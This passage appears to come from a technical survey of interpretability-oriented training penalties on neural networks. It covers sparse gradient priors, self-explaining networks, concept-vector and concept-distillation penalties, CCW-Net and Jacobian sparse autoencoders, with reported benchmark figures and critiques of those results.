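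A network can have sparse gradients without having small weights. On the income data, the gradient-penalised network had gradients that involved fewer features than those of the weight-penalised network, even though its weights had a much larger L1 norm (406 against 55). In the sepsis data, some laboratory values are dangerous when either too high or too low, so the gradient should change sign between the two extremes. The gradient-penalised network often learned a smoothly varying relationship, while the weight-penalised network's gradient generally kept the same sign throughout, even where this made no clinical sense.

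The feature counts in the table come from the same kind of gradient that the penalty shrinks. They show that the optimisation worked, but a feature with a small gradient can still matter, as snow does in the sigmoid example.

### Expected Gradients and the sparse attribution prior

Expected Gradients, from 2019, compares each input with baselines from the training data, so it accounts for more than small changes to the input. If half of the training photographs are full of snow and half have none, a snowy photograph gets a score of 4 against a baseline without snow and 0 against a baseline with snow. The average score is 2, which is the photograph's logit of 4 minus the mean logit of 2. Completeness also holds, with the average output over the baselines replacing the output at a single baseline.

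In benchmarks on synthetic data, Expected Gradients scored 3.73 at finding the features that raise the output, compared with 3.67 for Integrated Gradients, 0.10 for plain gradients and 0.03 for random scores. Plain gradients scored low because the labels were a linear function of the features. The gradient of a linear function is the same for every example, so it doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output in a particular case. With signs ignored, plain gradients scored 0.84 and Expected Gradients 0.91.

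The sparse attribution prior is the dataset-wide Gini penalty applied to Expected Gradients. For the ten-year survival experiment, Erion and colleagues used a US health survey of 13,000 people with 35 variables, which they encoded as 118 features. They trained on 100 people, used another 100 to choose the penalty strength and tested on the rest, repeating this 200 times with new random samples. They compared the prior with alternatives including L1 penalties on weights and on gradients, and the sparse group lasso, which encourages all the weights leaving an input to shrink together.

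The sparse prior gave higher AUC and a higher Gini coefficient than all of these. The table gives each comparison's T statistic, which is the mean difference across the 200 repetitions divided by its standard error. This statistic measures how reliable the advantage is, but not how large it is.

| Compared with | T for AUC | T for Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 22.2 | 45.8 |
| L1 on gradients | 18.3 | 40.0 |
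| Gini on gradients | 15.1 | 12.6 |
| L1 on Expected Gradients | 11.5 | 34.0 |
| Sparse group lasso | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| L1 on all weights | 4.3 | 16.0 |

The Gini coefficient and Expected Gradients both seem to matter, because the sparse prior that combines them also beat the Gini coefficient applied to plain gradients and the L1 norm applied to Expected Gradients. The closest competitor in AUC was the ordinary weight penalty (p = 0.00003). Comparing Gini coefficients favours the sparse prior by design, because the prior maximises that coefficient.

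Erion and colleagues describe their L1 gradient penalty as a global version of the Neural LASSO, meant to reduce the number of features used across the whole dataset. However, averaging absolute gradients over people and then summing over features gives the same total as summing first and then averaging, so the two penalties differ only in which output is differentiated. The order does matter for the Gini coefficient, which depends on how the features' averages compare with one another.

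In the experiment with related genes, which covered 218 leukaemia patients and 145 drugs, the penalised network predicted drug response better than an ordinary one over ten retrainings (p = 0.002). As a control, the graph of gene relationships was randomised, and the penalty then brought no significant improvement (p = 0.23), so the benefit came from the real gene relationships rather than from smoothing in general. Applying the same penalty to plain gradients also brought no significant improvement.

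Erion and colleagues also found that the top-ranked genes of the penalised network matched 155 known biological pathways, compared with two for the ordinary network. This is weaker evidence, because a penalty that spreads credit among related genes tends to produce such matches whether or not the predictions depend on those pathways.

When the penalty encouraged neighbouring pixels to have similar attributions, CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with Expected Gradients were more than twice as accurate as the baseline at high noise levels, but those trained with plain gradients were not. On MNIST, the two methods performed about equally well.

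### Exact attributions from one gradient

The sparse prior in the health experiment used all 100 training examples as baselines, which is practical only for a small network and dataset. In 2021, Hesse and colleagues avoided averaging over baselines by using networks without biases, for which gradient times input equals Integrated Gradients. In ordinary image networks, the two attributions differed by 79% to 98% on average. Without biases, they differed by at most 1.2%, due to the numerical approximation of the integral. Removing the biases lowered top-5 accuracy on ImageNet from 79.21% to 78.54% for AlexNet and from 90.44% to 90.25% for VGG16, both smaller drops than ResNet-50's.

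They tested attribution quality by blurring the least important pixels first and measuring how well the logit of the correct class was preserved. In a bias-free AlexNet, their method scored 7.38, the same as Integrated Gradients with 128 gradient computations. Expected Gradients with one baseline scored 5.41, and plain gradients scored 3.87, barely above the 3.81 for random scores. Plain gradients did better in another test, where blurring the pixels they ranked highest reduced accuracy slightly faster than blurring those ranked highest by any other method.

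Hesse and colleagues then repeated the health experiment with the same prior. Removing the biases had almost no effect on the unpenalised network, and their method gave a higher AUC than the other attribution methods that use one gradient. Expected Gradients was slightly better when it used more than 32 baselines. In the ResNet-50 timing test, their method used about 130 times less computation and 3.46 times less memory than Expected Gradients with 32 baselines.

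Removing the bias terms affects more than speed. A bias-free network always outputs zero for a zero input, and dimming an image by a constant factor scales all logits equally, so the predicted class stays the same. This made the bias-free AlexNet robust to low contrast, whereas the ordinary AlexNet lost accuracy. However, the attribution baseline has to be zero, so features with values close to zero receive little attribution even when they matter to the prediction.

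### Hidden units with separate inputs

The penalties so far act on the attributions of the network's output. *TANGOS* (Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, 2023) penalises the attributions of the units in a hidden layer instead. For each unit i, it computes the gradient aⁱ of the unit's activation with respect to the inputs, then adds two penalties. The specialisation penalty is the average L1 norm of these gradients. The orthogonalisation penalty is the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of them, |aⁱ · aʲ| / (‖aⁱ‖ ‖aʲ‖), which is 0 when two units respond to entirely different inputs and 1 when their gradients are proportional.

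Suppose two units have gradients (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Each has an L1 norm of 2, and their cosine similarity is 0. If both had the gradient (1, 1, 0, 0), the L1 norms would be the same but the similarity would be 1, so only the penalty on similarity distinguishes the two cases. In a weather-forecasting task, ordinary L2 weight regularisation made the gradients of hidden units about as sparse as TANGOS did, but the units increasingly responded to the same inputs. Since a layer of n units has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, Jeffares and colleagues sample 50 pairs for each example.

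The TANGOS paper explains the method's benefit by treating the hidden units as an ensemble of weak predictors. When the output weights sum to 1, the squared error of the ensemble equals the weighted average error of its members minus their diversity. Diversity here is how much the members' predictions vary around the ensemble's prediction. In the weather task, TANGOS was the only regulariser compared that reduced total error by increasing diversity.

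On 20 tabular datasets, TANGOS had the lowest error on ten and the second lowest on six. Its average rank among eight methods was 1.9 for regression and 1.7 for classification, compared with 3.4 and 2.7 for L2 regularisation, the next best (p = 0.006 and 0.026). Adding it to a tuned transformer for tabular data raised accuracy from 0.720 to 0.727 on one dataset and from 0.727 to 0.729 on another, level with CatBoost, a leading method based on decision trees.

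These experiments measure prediction, not the quality of explanations. TANGOS also does not necessarily concentrate the output's attributions on a few features. If ten hidden units each respond to a different feature and all contribute equally, every unit is specialised but the output still depends on ten features.

### Choosing the norm of an adversarial perturbation

Sparse gradients have been hard to obtain for natural images, as the CIFAR-10 result above suggests. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024) found in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* that penalising the gradient directly did not produce well-structured maps. They instead used adversarial training, which alters each image slightly to increase the loss and then trains the network on the altered image.

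Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. A small perturbation δ increases the loss by approximately δ · g. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the worst perturbation changes every pixel by ε in the direction of its gradient, which increases the loss by about ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|. For g = (0.5, −0.2, 0) and ε = 0.01, the increase is about 0.007. Training against this perturbation has about the same effect as an L1 penalty on the gradient. Unlike the penalty, this training doesn't need a second backward pass through the gradient calculation, because the perturbation can be treated as fixed once computed.

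Other limits on the perturbation correspond to other penalties. If the limit applies to the L2 norm of the perturbation within each patch of pixels, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the patches' gradient norms. A patch with gradients 3 and 4 then adds 5 to the sum, whereas the L1 norm would add 7. This group penalty can make the gradient zero across whole patches while leaving it nonzero at several pixels in the others. A third limit corresponds to the elastic net, which adds a squared penalty to the L1 norm and should make the selection of pixels more stable. All these equivalences rely on the linear approximation, so they hold only for small perturbations.

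Gong and colleagues tested the method on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. DiffROAR, in the last column, compares the predictive information left in images after removing the lowest-ranked pixels with that left after removing the highest-ranked pixels. Higher values are better.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Gini (%) | DiffROAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.04 | 46.53 | 1.81 |
| L1, ε = 0.01 | 90.46 | 56.73 | 2.95 |
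| L1, ε = 0.10 | 78.85 | 65.53 | 1.97 |
| Group norm, ε = 0.10 | 86.83 | 50.07 | 2.57 |
| Group norm, ε = 1.00 | 83.80 | 52.70 | 0.40 |
| Elastic net, ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.05 | 87.67 | 57.35 | 3.24 |

A weak L1 penalty improved all three measures. A penalty ten times stronger gave the sparsest maps, but accuracy was more than 11 points lower than with the weak penalty, and most of the gain in DiffROAR disappeared. With the strongest group penalty, the maps were sparser than those from ordinary training but identified informative pixels less well.

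Adversarial training also made the maps more stable. Gong and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random seeds, with a tenth of the training data exchanged, and found that the two networks' maps agreed more closely when trained adversarially. The elastic net gave the best agreement.

They also claim that their maps lose no fidelity, unlike maps sparsified after training. In one example, sparsifying after training reduced a fidelity score to 17% of the original gradient map's, while adversarial training kept it at 100%. But the score is relative to the plain gradient map, which is exactly what their method displays, so it would be 100% for any network. It confirms that nobody edited the gradient, but doesn't show whether the gradient correctly predicts the effect of changing the image.

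### Few pixels are not few concepts

Gong and colleagues also trained bird classifiers to match the gaze of human experts. As they strengthened the penalty, the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the network's maps and in the gaze maps rose from 33% to 51%, and accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. The original maps covered the whole bird, while the experts often looked at one part, such as the head.

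Even if such a map narrowed further, to a few pixels on the beak, it would not show whether the network uses the beak's curve, length or colour. All three involve the same pixels, and a pixel's gradient adds up its effects through all of them. If brightening a pixel raises "curved beak" at a rate of 0.3, and that concept raises the logit at a rate of 2.0, the pixel's derivative is 0.6. It is also 0.6 if the pixel raises "curved beak", "long beak" and "yellow beak" at a rate of 0.1 each and each concept raises the logit at a rate of 2.0. With equal activations, the effective number of concepts is 1 in the first network and 3 in the second, but their pixel maps can be identical. Telling the networks apart requires changing one concept at a time, such as recolouring the beak without altering its shape.

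The same ambiguity affects text. A language model's attribution might fall entirely on the token "Dallas", but the model could be using it as the name of a city, as a place in Texas or as a sign that the text is American.

One concept can involve many inputs. "Striped plumage" may cover most of a bird, so if a network used only this concept, its effective number of concepts would be 1, but its pixel map would spread over thousands of pixels. A penalty on the Gini coefficient or entropy of the pixel scores would favour a network that relied on a small patch over this one, whatever the patch represented. Something similar may have happened with the newsgroup posts, because religious belief is a single topic but people use far more than 35 different words to express it.

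## Penalties on the gradient with respect to concepts

Training can distinguish a network that uses one beak concept from one that uses three only by working with ∂ℓ/∂cⱼ, the derivative of the logit with respect to each concept. This derivative exists only if something in the network represents the concept, such as a variable, a direction in a hidden layer or a learned feature. Published methods differ mainly in how they obtain the derivative. Few penalize it to concentrate the evidence. More often, they do so to make the displayed concept weights correct or to stop the network from using a particular concept.

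### Self-explaining neural networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, keep the weighted sum of a linear model but let the coefficients vary with the input. Their self-explaining neural network computes

f(x) = Σᵢ θᵢ(x) hᵢ(x)

where hᵢ(x) is the activation of concept i and θᵢ(x) is its weight for this input. One network produces the concepts and another, usually larger, produces the weights. The explanation of an output is the list of activations and weights.

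The formula alone does not make the weights informative. Suppose there is one concept, h(x) = x, and its weight is θ(x) = x, so the output is f(x) = θ(x)h(x) = x². At x = 1 the weight is 1, but the derivative of the output with respect to the concept is 2. A network could also fix a concept at 1 and compute the whole output in its weight, in which case the explanation would only restate the output.

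If the weights were constants, θ would be the exact derivative of f with respect to the concepts. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want this to hold approximately around each input. Enforcing it directly is difficult, so they use the chain rule. For a function of the concepts alone, ∇ₓf = ∇ₕf · Jₕ, where Jₕ is the Jacobian of the concepts, the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the input. Putting θ(x) in place of ∇ₕf gives a condition whose terms a program can all compute. The loss measures how far the network is from meeting it:

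L_θ = ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀ Jₕ(x)‖

By the product rule, the gradient of f is Σᵢ θᵢ∇hᵢ + Σᵢ hᵢ∇θᵢ. The first sum is θᵀJₕ, so L_θ is the norm of the second, and the penalty reduces the part of the output's slope that comes from changes in the weights. For f(x) = x², this part is 1 at x = 1. For a concept fixed at 1, Jₕ is zero and L_θ is the norm of the whole gradient, so the network can reduce the loss only by becoming flatter or by moving its computation into the concepts. When L_θ is zero, a small change in the input changes the output as if the weights were fixed, and θᵢhᵢ acts as activation times gradient.

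The loss can be zero even when individual weights are unstable. Suppose "red wing" and "red shoulder" always have the same activation h, and their weights always add up to 2. The output is 2h however the total is split between the two weights. The split can change from one photograph to the next while ∇θ₁ + ∇θ₂, and therefore L_θ, stays at zero. In a bottleneck with constant linear weights, ∇θ is zero by construction, so the penalty is unnecessary.

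The explanation stays short because the designer chooses a small number of concepts and because of how the network learns them, not because of the gradient loss. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola train h as the encoder of an autoencoder, so that a decoder can rebuild the input from the concepts, and add a sparsity penalty so that each input needs only a few. The full objective is the classification loss plus λL_θ plus ξLₕ, where Lₕ is the loss for learning the concepts. No term in this objective ties a concept to a description, so people interpret each concept from the training examples that activate it most. On MNIST, one concept was most active on the diagonal strokes of sevens and another on stylised twos.

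Accuracy on MNIST fell only from 99.11% without the gradient loss to 98.7% at its strongest setting. On data about criminal reoffending, the self-explaining network reached 82.0%, compared with 78.5% for logistic regression. The experiments measured stability as the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the concepts, over a small neighbourhood of each input. Increasing λ, the weight on the gradient loss, made explanations more stable but reduced accuracy somewhat, although the penalty often improved accuracy too. Self-explaining networks were also more stable than every post-hoc method tested. In one example, noise on a digit changed the predicted probability by at most 0.0001, but the post-hoc explanations changed visibly.

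Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested faithfulness by setting one θᵢ to zero and comparing the drop in probability with the stated relevance. Because the output is a sum, setting θᵢ to zero lowers the class score by exactly θᵢhᵢ whether or not training included L_θ. The test therefore supports the additive architecture more than the gradient loss. The gradient loss matters instead for predicting what happens when the input changes slightly.

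### Penalising one concept direction

A concept activation vector can be used to penalise an ordinary network's sensitivity to a concept without changing its architecture. If a(x) is the activation vector at some layer and v is the concept vector, the derivative of an output f along the concept is the dot product ∇ₐf · v. If the gradient is (2, 1) and v = (1, 0), the derivative is 2, so moving the activations by 0.1 along v raises the output by about 0.2.

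Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, fine-tune a trained network with the square of this number as a penalty:

Ω = (∇ₐf(a(x)) · v)²

They freeze every layer up to the one where they computed v, because changing those layers might stop v from representing the concept. To stop one class from using a concept that other classes need, they differentiate only that class's output. To remove the concept from every class, they differentiate a sum of all outputs with random signs. Random signs worked better than plain addition, which lets opposite effects cancel. For example, if a concept raises one logit at a rate of 2 and lowers another at the same rate, the penalty under plain addition is 0. With random signs, the cross terms average to zero, and the expected penalty is 2² + 2² = 8.

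*Concept Distillation* (Gupta, Saini and Narayanan, 2023) instead penalises |cos(∇ₐL, v)|, the absolute cosine of the angle between the gradient of the task loss and the concept vector. Using one minus this value as the loss makes the network more sensitive to the concept. The network cannot lower the cosine by shrinking all its gradients. For example, with v = (1, 0), gradients of (2, 1) and (0.02, 0.01) both have a cosine of 0.89, while the squared dot product falls from 4 to 0.0004. The cosine therefore measures the concept's effect relative to the network's overall local sensitivity, while the dot product measures the effect's absolute size.

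In the most accurate version of Concept Distillation, Gupta and colleagues replace the gradient of the task loss with the gradient of the average squared distance between an image's activations and a few cluster centres of its class, called prototypes. This gradient is 2(a(x) − P̄), where a(x) is the image's activations and P̄ is the mean of the prototypes. The concept loss therefore depends on how far an image lies from its class average along the concept direction, and it does not constrain how later layers use the activations. In an ablation on coloured digits, accuracy was 25.6% with the gradient of the logit, 30.9% with the gradient of the task loss and 41.8% with prototypes.

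The coloured digits come from a version of MNIST in which each digit has its own colour in training and the test set reverses the colours. The table gives test accuracy in percent for this shortcut and two others. For comparison, it includes methods that penalise input features.

| Shortcut | No correction | Input gradients | Expected Gradients | Contextual decomposition | Concept Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
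| Colour of the digit | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10.0 | 31.0 | 41.8 |
| Texture of the digit | 11.2 | 11.4 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 48.8 |
| Grey patch at the border | 52.8 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 98.6 |

All the methods remove the influence of a grey patch because the patch and the digit occupy different pixels. Colour and texture occupy the same pixels as the digit's shape, so a penalty on pixels cannot separate them from it. Adding a penalty on input gradients to Concept Distillation raised its accuracy on coloured digits further, to 50.9%.

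Dreyer and colleagues found a similar contrast after planting shortcuts in three datasets: a timestamp in photographs, extra brightness in hand X-rays, and a message hidden in the least significant bits of skin-lesion images. Penalising input gradients reduced reliance on the timestamp but tended to fail on the brightness and the hidden message, which are not confined to one part of the image. Judging by the heat maps, correction with the concept vector reduced reliance on the shortcuts most consistently.

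A network can still rely heavily on a concept after a penalty has reduced its concept gradient. Gupta and colleagues trained a gender classifier on pictures of young women and old men and tested it on old women and young men. The penalty lowered the TCAV score for age, which measures how often the concept derivative is positive, from 0.78 to 0.13, but raised accuracy only from 56.9% to 63%. Accuracy is the better guide to how far the network had stopped using age, because the TCAV score measures nearly the same quantity as the penalty.

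### When the concept vector is wrong

A classifier that detects a concept well may still give the wrong direction for a penalty. Suppose one neuron's activation is the strength of a concept plus the brightness of the lighting, and a second neuron's activation is the brightness alone. Adding the concept to an image moves the activations in the direction (1, 0). A linear classifier detects the concept better with weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second neuron's activation cancels the lighting. A penalty on the gradient along (1, −1) is zero for a network whose gradient is (1, 1), even though the concept still raises its output at a rate of 1. The same penalty is positive for a network whose gradient is (0, 1), even though that network ignores the concept.

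Dreyer and colleagues avoid this problem with a vector computed from correlations:

v = Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄)

where t is 1 for images with the concept and 0 for the rest, and the bars denote averages. This vector points from the average activation without the concept to the average with it. In the example, it is (1, 0) as long as lighting is unrelated to the concept in the chosen images.

They checked the vectors by adding each planted shortcut to images and recording how the activations moved. In VGG-16, an image network, the correlation vectors had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with the average movement. Vectors from support vector machines, logistic regression and other classifiers stayed below 0.6, an angle of more than 53 degrees. For all three planted shortcuts, heat maps for accurate and inaccurate vectors highlighted the right features about equally well, so they did not reveal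 the difference.

A biased network can also confuse the concept with the class. In the coloured digits, for example, every training zero is red. Gupta and colleagues trained a classifier on the biased network's own activations to find a vector for "red", but the vector's cosine similarity with the activations for red patches was −0.023. They therefore took the vector from DINO, a large network trained on many images without labels, and used an autoencoder to translate it into the smaller network's activation space. The translated vector's similarity with red patches was 0.287, and using this vector raised accuracy on the reversed colours from 27.0% to 41.8%.

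The benefit depends on what the larger network, the teacher, has learned. Gupta and colleagues also tried small teachers trained on coloured digits with different degrees of bias. The student reached 40.5% with 5% bias, 30.4% with 25% bias, and 23.6% with total bias, which is worse than having no teacher. A teacher trained on ordinary grey digits had no bias but also no representation of colour to pass on, and its student also reached only 23.6%.

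A concept vector can be bad even when it detects the concept accurately. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained classifiers to detect 148 kinds of object, such as horses, in the activations of an ImageNet network. For each object, they then trained a second classifier whose only positive examples were pictures without the object that the first classifier had mistaken for positives. The second classifier was trained on no pictures of the object, yet it detected the object with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the first. The two classifiers' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors of sink and toilet, two separate but related objects.

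A penalty along such a vector would partly act on things that often appear with horses, perhaps fields or fences. Gupta and colleagues keep only vectors whose classifier exceeds 70% accuracy, a threshold that the average deliberately wrong classifier would pass. This shows that the filter is weak protection against bad vectors, but not that Concept Distillation used any, since the two studies use different networks and concepts.

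### Concepts that are not straight directions

Sometimes no single vector can represent a concept. Suppose the concept is the squared distance of a two-dimensional activation from the origin, g(a) = a₁² + a₂², and the network's output equals g. The derivative of the output with respect to the concept is 1 everywhere. But the derivative along the fixed vector (1, 0) is 2 at the point (1, 0), 0 at (0, 1) and −2 at (−1, 0). A penalty on the average of these three derivatives would be zero, even though the output depends only on the concept.

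The Concept Gradient formula of Bai and colleagues, (∇g · ∇f)/‖∇g‖², gives 1 at all three points because ∇g changes direction with the input. They obtain g by fine-tuning a copy of the network to predict the concept. On real data with labelled concepts, they counted how many of those concepts appeared among a method's 30 highest-scoring ones. Concept Gradient beat concept vectors by 6% at each method's best layer and by 30% averaged over layers. The choice of layer matters for both methods because an early layer holds redundant information, and f and g may rely on different parts of it.

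Derivatives with respect to several concepts can be computed separately, one concept at a time, or jointly. For example, let y = x₀ + x₁, with concepts c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₀ + 0.1x₁. The separate derivatives are 1 and 1.09. The joint derivatives are −9 and 10, because y = −9c₀ + 10c₁ is the only way to write y in terms of both concepts. The joint derivatives are exact but contain large opposing terms, while the separate ones count the overlap between concepts twice. Bai and colleagues found that separate derivatives agreed better with human labels, which is a reason to prefer them for plausibility. A concentration penalty would require the same choice, and shares computed from separate derivatives would not divide up the output.

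Bai and colleagues use the formula only to explain trained networks. It would become a penalty if its square replaced Dreyer and colleagues' dot product. With the lower layers frozen, a program could compute ∇g once for each training image. As with vectors, the hard part would be that g can learn a correlated feature instead of the concept.

### Guiding a vision transformer towards concept regions

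*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) uses a language model and a segmentation model to correct vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. The language model, GPT-4o-mini, suggested features for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird. The segmentation model, GroundedSAM, which outlines whatever a text prompt describes, then located these features in the images. Elisha and colleagues discarded concepts that GroundedSAM rarely found, which left 1,852 concepts for 500 classes. For each image, they merged the outlines of all its concepts into one mask.

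The fine-tuning does not differentiate the output with respect to these concepts. It uses AttnLRP, a method that passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the image patches, giving each patch p a relevance Φₚ between 0 and 1. Two alignment terms compare the relevance with the mask:

L_concept = −average of ln Φₚ over patches inside the mask

L_background = −average of ln(1 − Φₚ) over patches outside it

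A patch inside the mask adds 0.11 to its average if its relevance is 0.9 and 2.30 if its relevance is 0.1. For a patch outside, these values are reversed. A third term is the cross-entropy between the network's output and the class it currently predicts. Elisha and colleagues report that fine-tuning without this term produces maps that resemble the masks but severely reduces accuracy. The total loss is 0.8 times the weighted sum of the first two terms, with weights of 0.5 and 1.2, plus 0.2 times the third.

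Fine-tuning used 1,500 images, three for each of 500 ImageNet classes. The table gives accuracy in percent for ViT-B, a standard vision transformer. ImageNet-A contains photographs that ordinary ImageNet models misclassify, ImageNet-R contains drawings and other renditions, and ObjectNet varies the background and viewpoint.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
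| Original network | 81.53 | 16.09 | 33.81 | 35.12 |
| All three terms | 82.57 | 24.11 | 36.34 | 42.29 |
| Without the prediction term | 79.82 | 17.96 | 34.29 | 39.65 |
| Without the background term | 82.50 | 19.14 | 35.13 | 41.70 |
| Without the concept term | 81.26 | 24.10 | 34.37 | 42.14 |
| Correct labels in place of predictions | 82.61 | 21.35 | 34.56 | 41.55 |

The concept term contributed little to the improvement on ImageNet-A or ObjectNet. On ImageNet-A, the alignment term that suppresses the background helped more than the other alignment term. Across four networks, ImageNet-A accuracy rose by an average of 8.0 points for classes that were not in the fine-tuning data and 7.3 points for classes that were.

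Elisha and colleagues also compared concept masks with outlines of the whole object. On ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned network scored 26.05% with concept masks and 24.12% with object outlines. This difference is hard to interpret because results for what appears to be the same fine-tuned network on the same dataset vary across the paper's experiments (24.11%, 26.05% and 27.76%).

Merging the masks also limits the method's use for concept attribution. The loss is the same whether the network uses the beak's length or its colour, and it is lowest when every patch of every listed part has high relevance. It therefore encourages the map to cover all the concepts rather than a few. The overlap between ViT-B's maps and human outlines of the object rose from 62.9% to 68.2%, but this overlap measures plausibility, and the maps were trained to match similar outlines.

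### Penalising the effect of switching a concept

Derivatives miss a concept's effect where the output is locally flat. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing the output before and after a concept changes completely. Its system, CCW-Net, adds a concept encoder and a new output layer to a frozen network. Each concept is a vector whose length shows whether the concept is present and whose direction can represent the form it takes. The output layer uses attention without bias terms, so a zero vector adds nothing to the output.

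Four alignment losses act on the effects of such changes:

- Sufficiency: the effects of the present concepts, each switched on alone, must add up to the correct output.
- Independence: the separate effects of all concepts must add up to the effect of switching them all on together.
- Necessity: replacing an absent concept with a present version must leave the output unchanged. A separate generative model supplies the replacement vector.
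- Presence: each concept labelled present must have at least an equal share of the total effect.

An output layer that computed the smaller of two concept activations would violate independence. If both activations are 1, each has no effect alone but together they produce 1, so the squared error is 1. The presence loss directly discourages concentration. In the bird example, with a logit of 3.2 and four concepts present, each concept would have to contribute at least 0.8 to avoid a penalty, so contributions of 0.3 and 0.1 would incur penalties of 0.25 and 0.49.

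Necessity is a questionable requirement for some uses of concepts. A person who changes "red wing" from absent to present in a concept bottleneck expects the species scores to change, but this loss trains the network not to change them. A vector lets the output layer treat a replacement differently from a concept that was really there, while a single number barely allows this. This may be one reason the losses helped vector concepts more than scalar ones.

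To evaluate the result, Rountree and colleagues swapped concept vectors between similar test inputs and calculated what share of the output change came from concepts labelled present. For birds, they instead set each concept to absent in turn. The table gives this share as a percentage, with 95% confidence intervals over ten training runs.

| Task | Earlier concept model | CCW-Net without the losses | CCW-Net with the losses |
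|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control | 50.0 ± 6.2 | 88.1 ± 4.3 | 94.5 ± 2.2 |
| Car racing | 33.1 ± 1.6 | 87.5 ± 4.9 | 89.8 ± 2.5 |
| Bird species | 41.6 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.3 | – |

The architecture accounts for most of the improvement. Two of four concepts are always present in the aircraft task and one of three in car racing, so spreading the effect evenly over all concepts would give the earlier models' 50% and 33%. Yet those models predicted the concepts with at least 90% accuracy. The bird comparison involves no alignment losses. It uses a concept bottleneck of the kind Koh and colleagues built, and 58% of the effect in that model came from concepts labelled absent. Some of that effect may be legitimate, since the absence of a feature can be good evidence about a species.

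The ablations also suggest that the form of the concepts can matter more than the losses. The car-racing results in the table use one number per concept. With 16 numbers per concept, the share was 63.5% without the losses, 75.3% with all four, and 77.2% with necessity alone. Scalar concepts without the losses therefore did better than vector concepts with all four. In the aircraft task, the full system scored 97.3% in the ablation runs. Removing sufficiency lowered the share to 94.4%, removing independence lowered it to 94.8%, and removing presence raised it to 98.0%.

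Mislabelled concepts did more damage than any of these removals. When 10% of the labels were wrong, the share fell from 97.3% to 71.6% in the aircraft task, but concept accuracy hardly changed (96.4% to 96.2%). Using labels for only 10% of the data lowered the share less, to 93.3%.

### Sparse connections between learned features

Language models have no labelled concepts, so methods for them usually rely on the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An ordinary SAE makes few features active at once but does not limit how many earlier features each one depends on. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, add a penalty on these dependencies. They train one SAE on the input x of an MLP, the two-layer network inside each transformer layer, and another on its output y. The loss is

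‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |∂sᵢ/∂cⱼ|

where x̂ and ŷ are the reconstructions, cⱼ is an input feature, sᵢ is an output feature and k is the number of features that each SAE keeps active. The derivatives pass through the input SAE's decoder, the MLP and the output SAE's encoder. If most of them are near zero, each output feature depends on only a few input features.

With 32,000 features in each SAE and 1,000 tokens per batch, the full Jacobian would have about a trillion entries. Farnik and colleagues reduce this by keeping only the k largest activations on each side. With k = 32, at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 derivatives per token can differ from zero, about a millionth of the full number. They also avoid running a separate backward pass for each active output feature, because the chain rule gives the whole block at once:

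J = E W₂ diag(φ′) W₁ D

Here W₁ and W₂ are the MLP's weight matrices, and φ′ contains the slopes of its activation function. D and E are the parts of the input decoder and output encoder that belong to the active features. Computing this takes three matrix multiplications and some element-by-element operations. On a small language model, training the pair of SAEs took 72 minutes. A single ordinary SAE took 33 minutes, so two would take about 66, and the penalty added roughly 9%.

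Farnik and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models, a family of small open language models. The Jacobians were much sparser than with ordinary SAEs, while reconstruction was only slightly worse and the features scored about as well on automatic tests of interpretability. The combined function from input features to output features was also close to linear. The derivative here therefore predicts well what happens when a feature changes by a larger amount, which is not generally true of pixel gradients.

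The same training produced much less sparsity on transformers with random weights, where automatic feature descriptions can still score well. This suggests that the sparse connections partly reflect something the language model learned. However, among dictionaries that reconstruct almost equally well, the penalty still selects one whose connections look sparse.

Training Jacobian SAEs changes only the dictionary and leaves the language model's weights fixed. The model computes its answers as before, and only the description of that computation becomes shorter. By contrast, training a self-explaining network or fine-tuning a network along a concept vector can change the evidence the network relies on. Training transcoders, which are wider networks with sparse hidden layers that imitate an MLP, also leaves the original model unchanged.

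Extending the penalty from one MLP to a whole attribution graph, which links features across all layers and tokens, would take far more computation. In a 24-layer model with 32 active features per layer at each of 1,000 tokens, a single text has 768,000 active features. In about 140 billion pairs of these, one feature could influence the other because it is in an earlier layer and at the same or an earlier token. The short formula for an MLP does not cover paths through attention and several layers. One backward pass gives the derivatives of one quantity with respect to everything before it, which is enough to attribute a single logit to all its concepts. A full graph would need a backward pass for every feature, and training would have to differentiate through all of those passes. Sampling a few target features at each step would reduce the computation, but each update would then constrain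 only a small part of the graph.

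## Training for agreement between explanation methods and between transformed inputs

A consistency penalty computes two attributions for the same output and penalises the difference between them, whereas a concentration penalty shortens a single attribution. The two attributions can come from different methods applied to one input, or from one method applied to an input and an altered copy. The main published versions work on input features or image regions, not on concepts.

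### Agreement between attribution methods

Attribution methods often rank the features of the same input differently. Krishna and colleagues (2022) named this the disagreement problem and argued that when methods disagree, practitioners have little evidence for trusting one over another. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) train models so that attribution methods disagree less.

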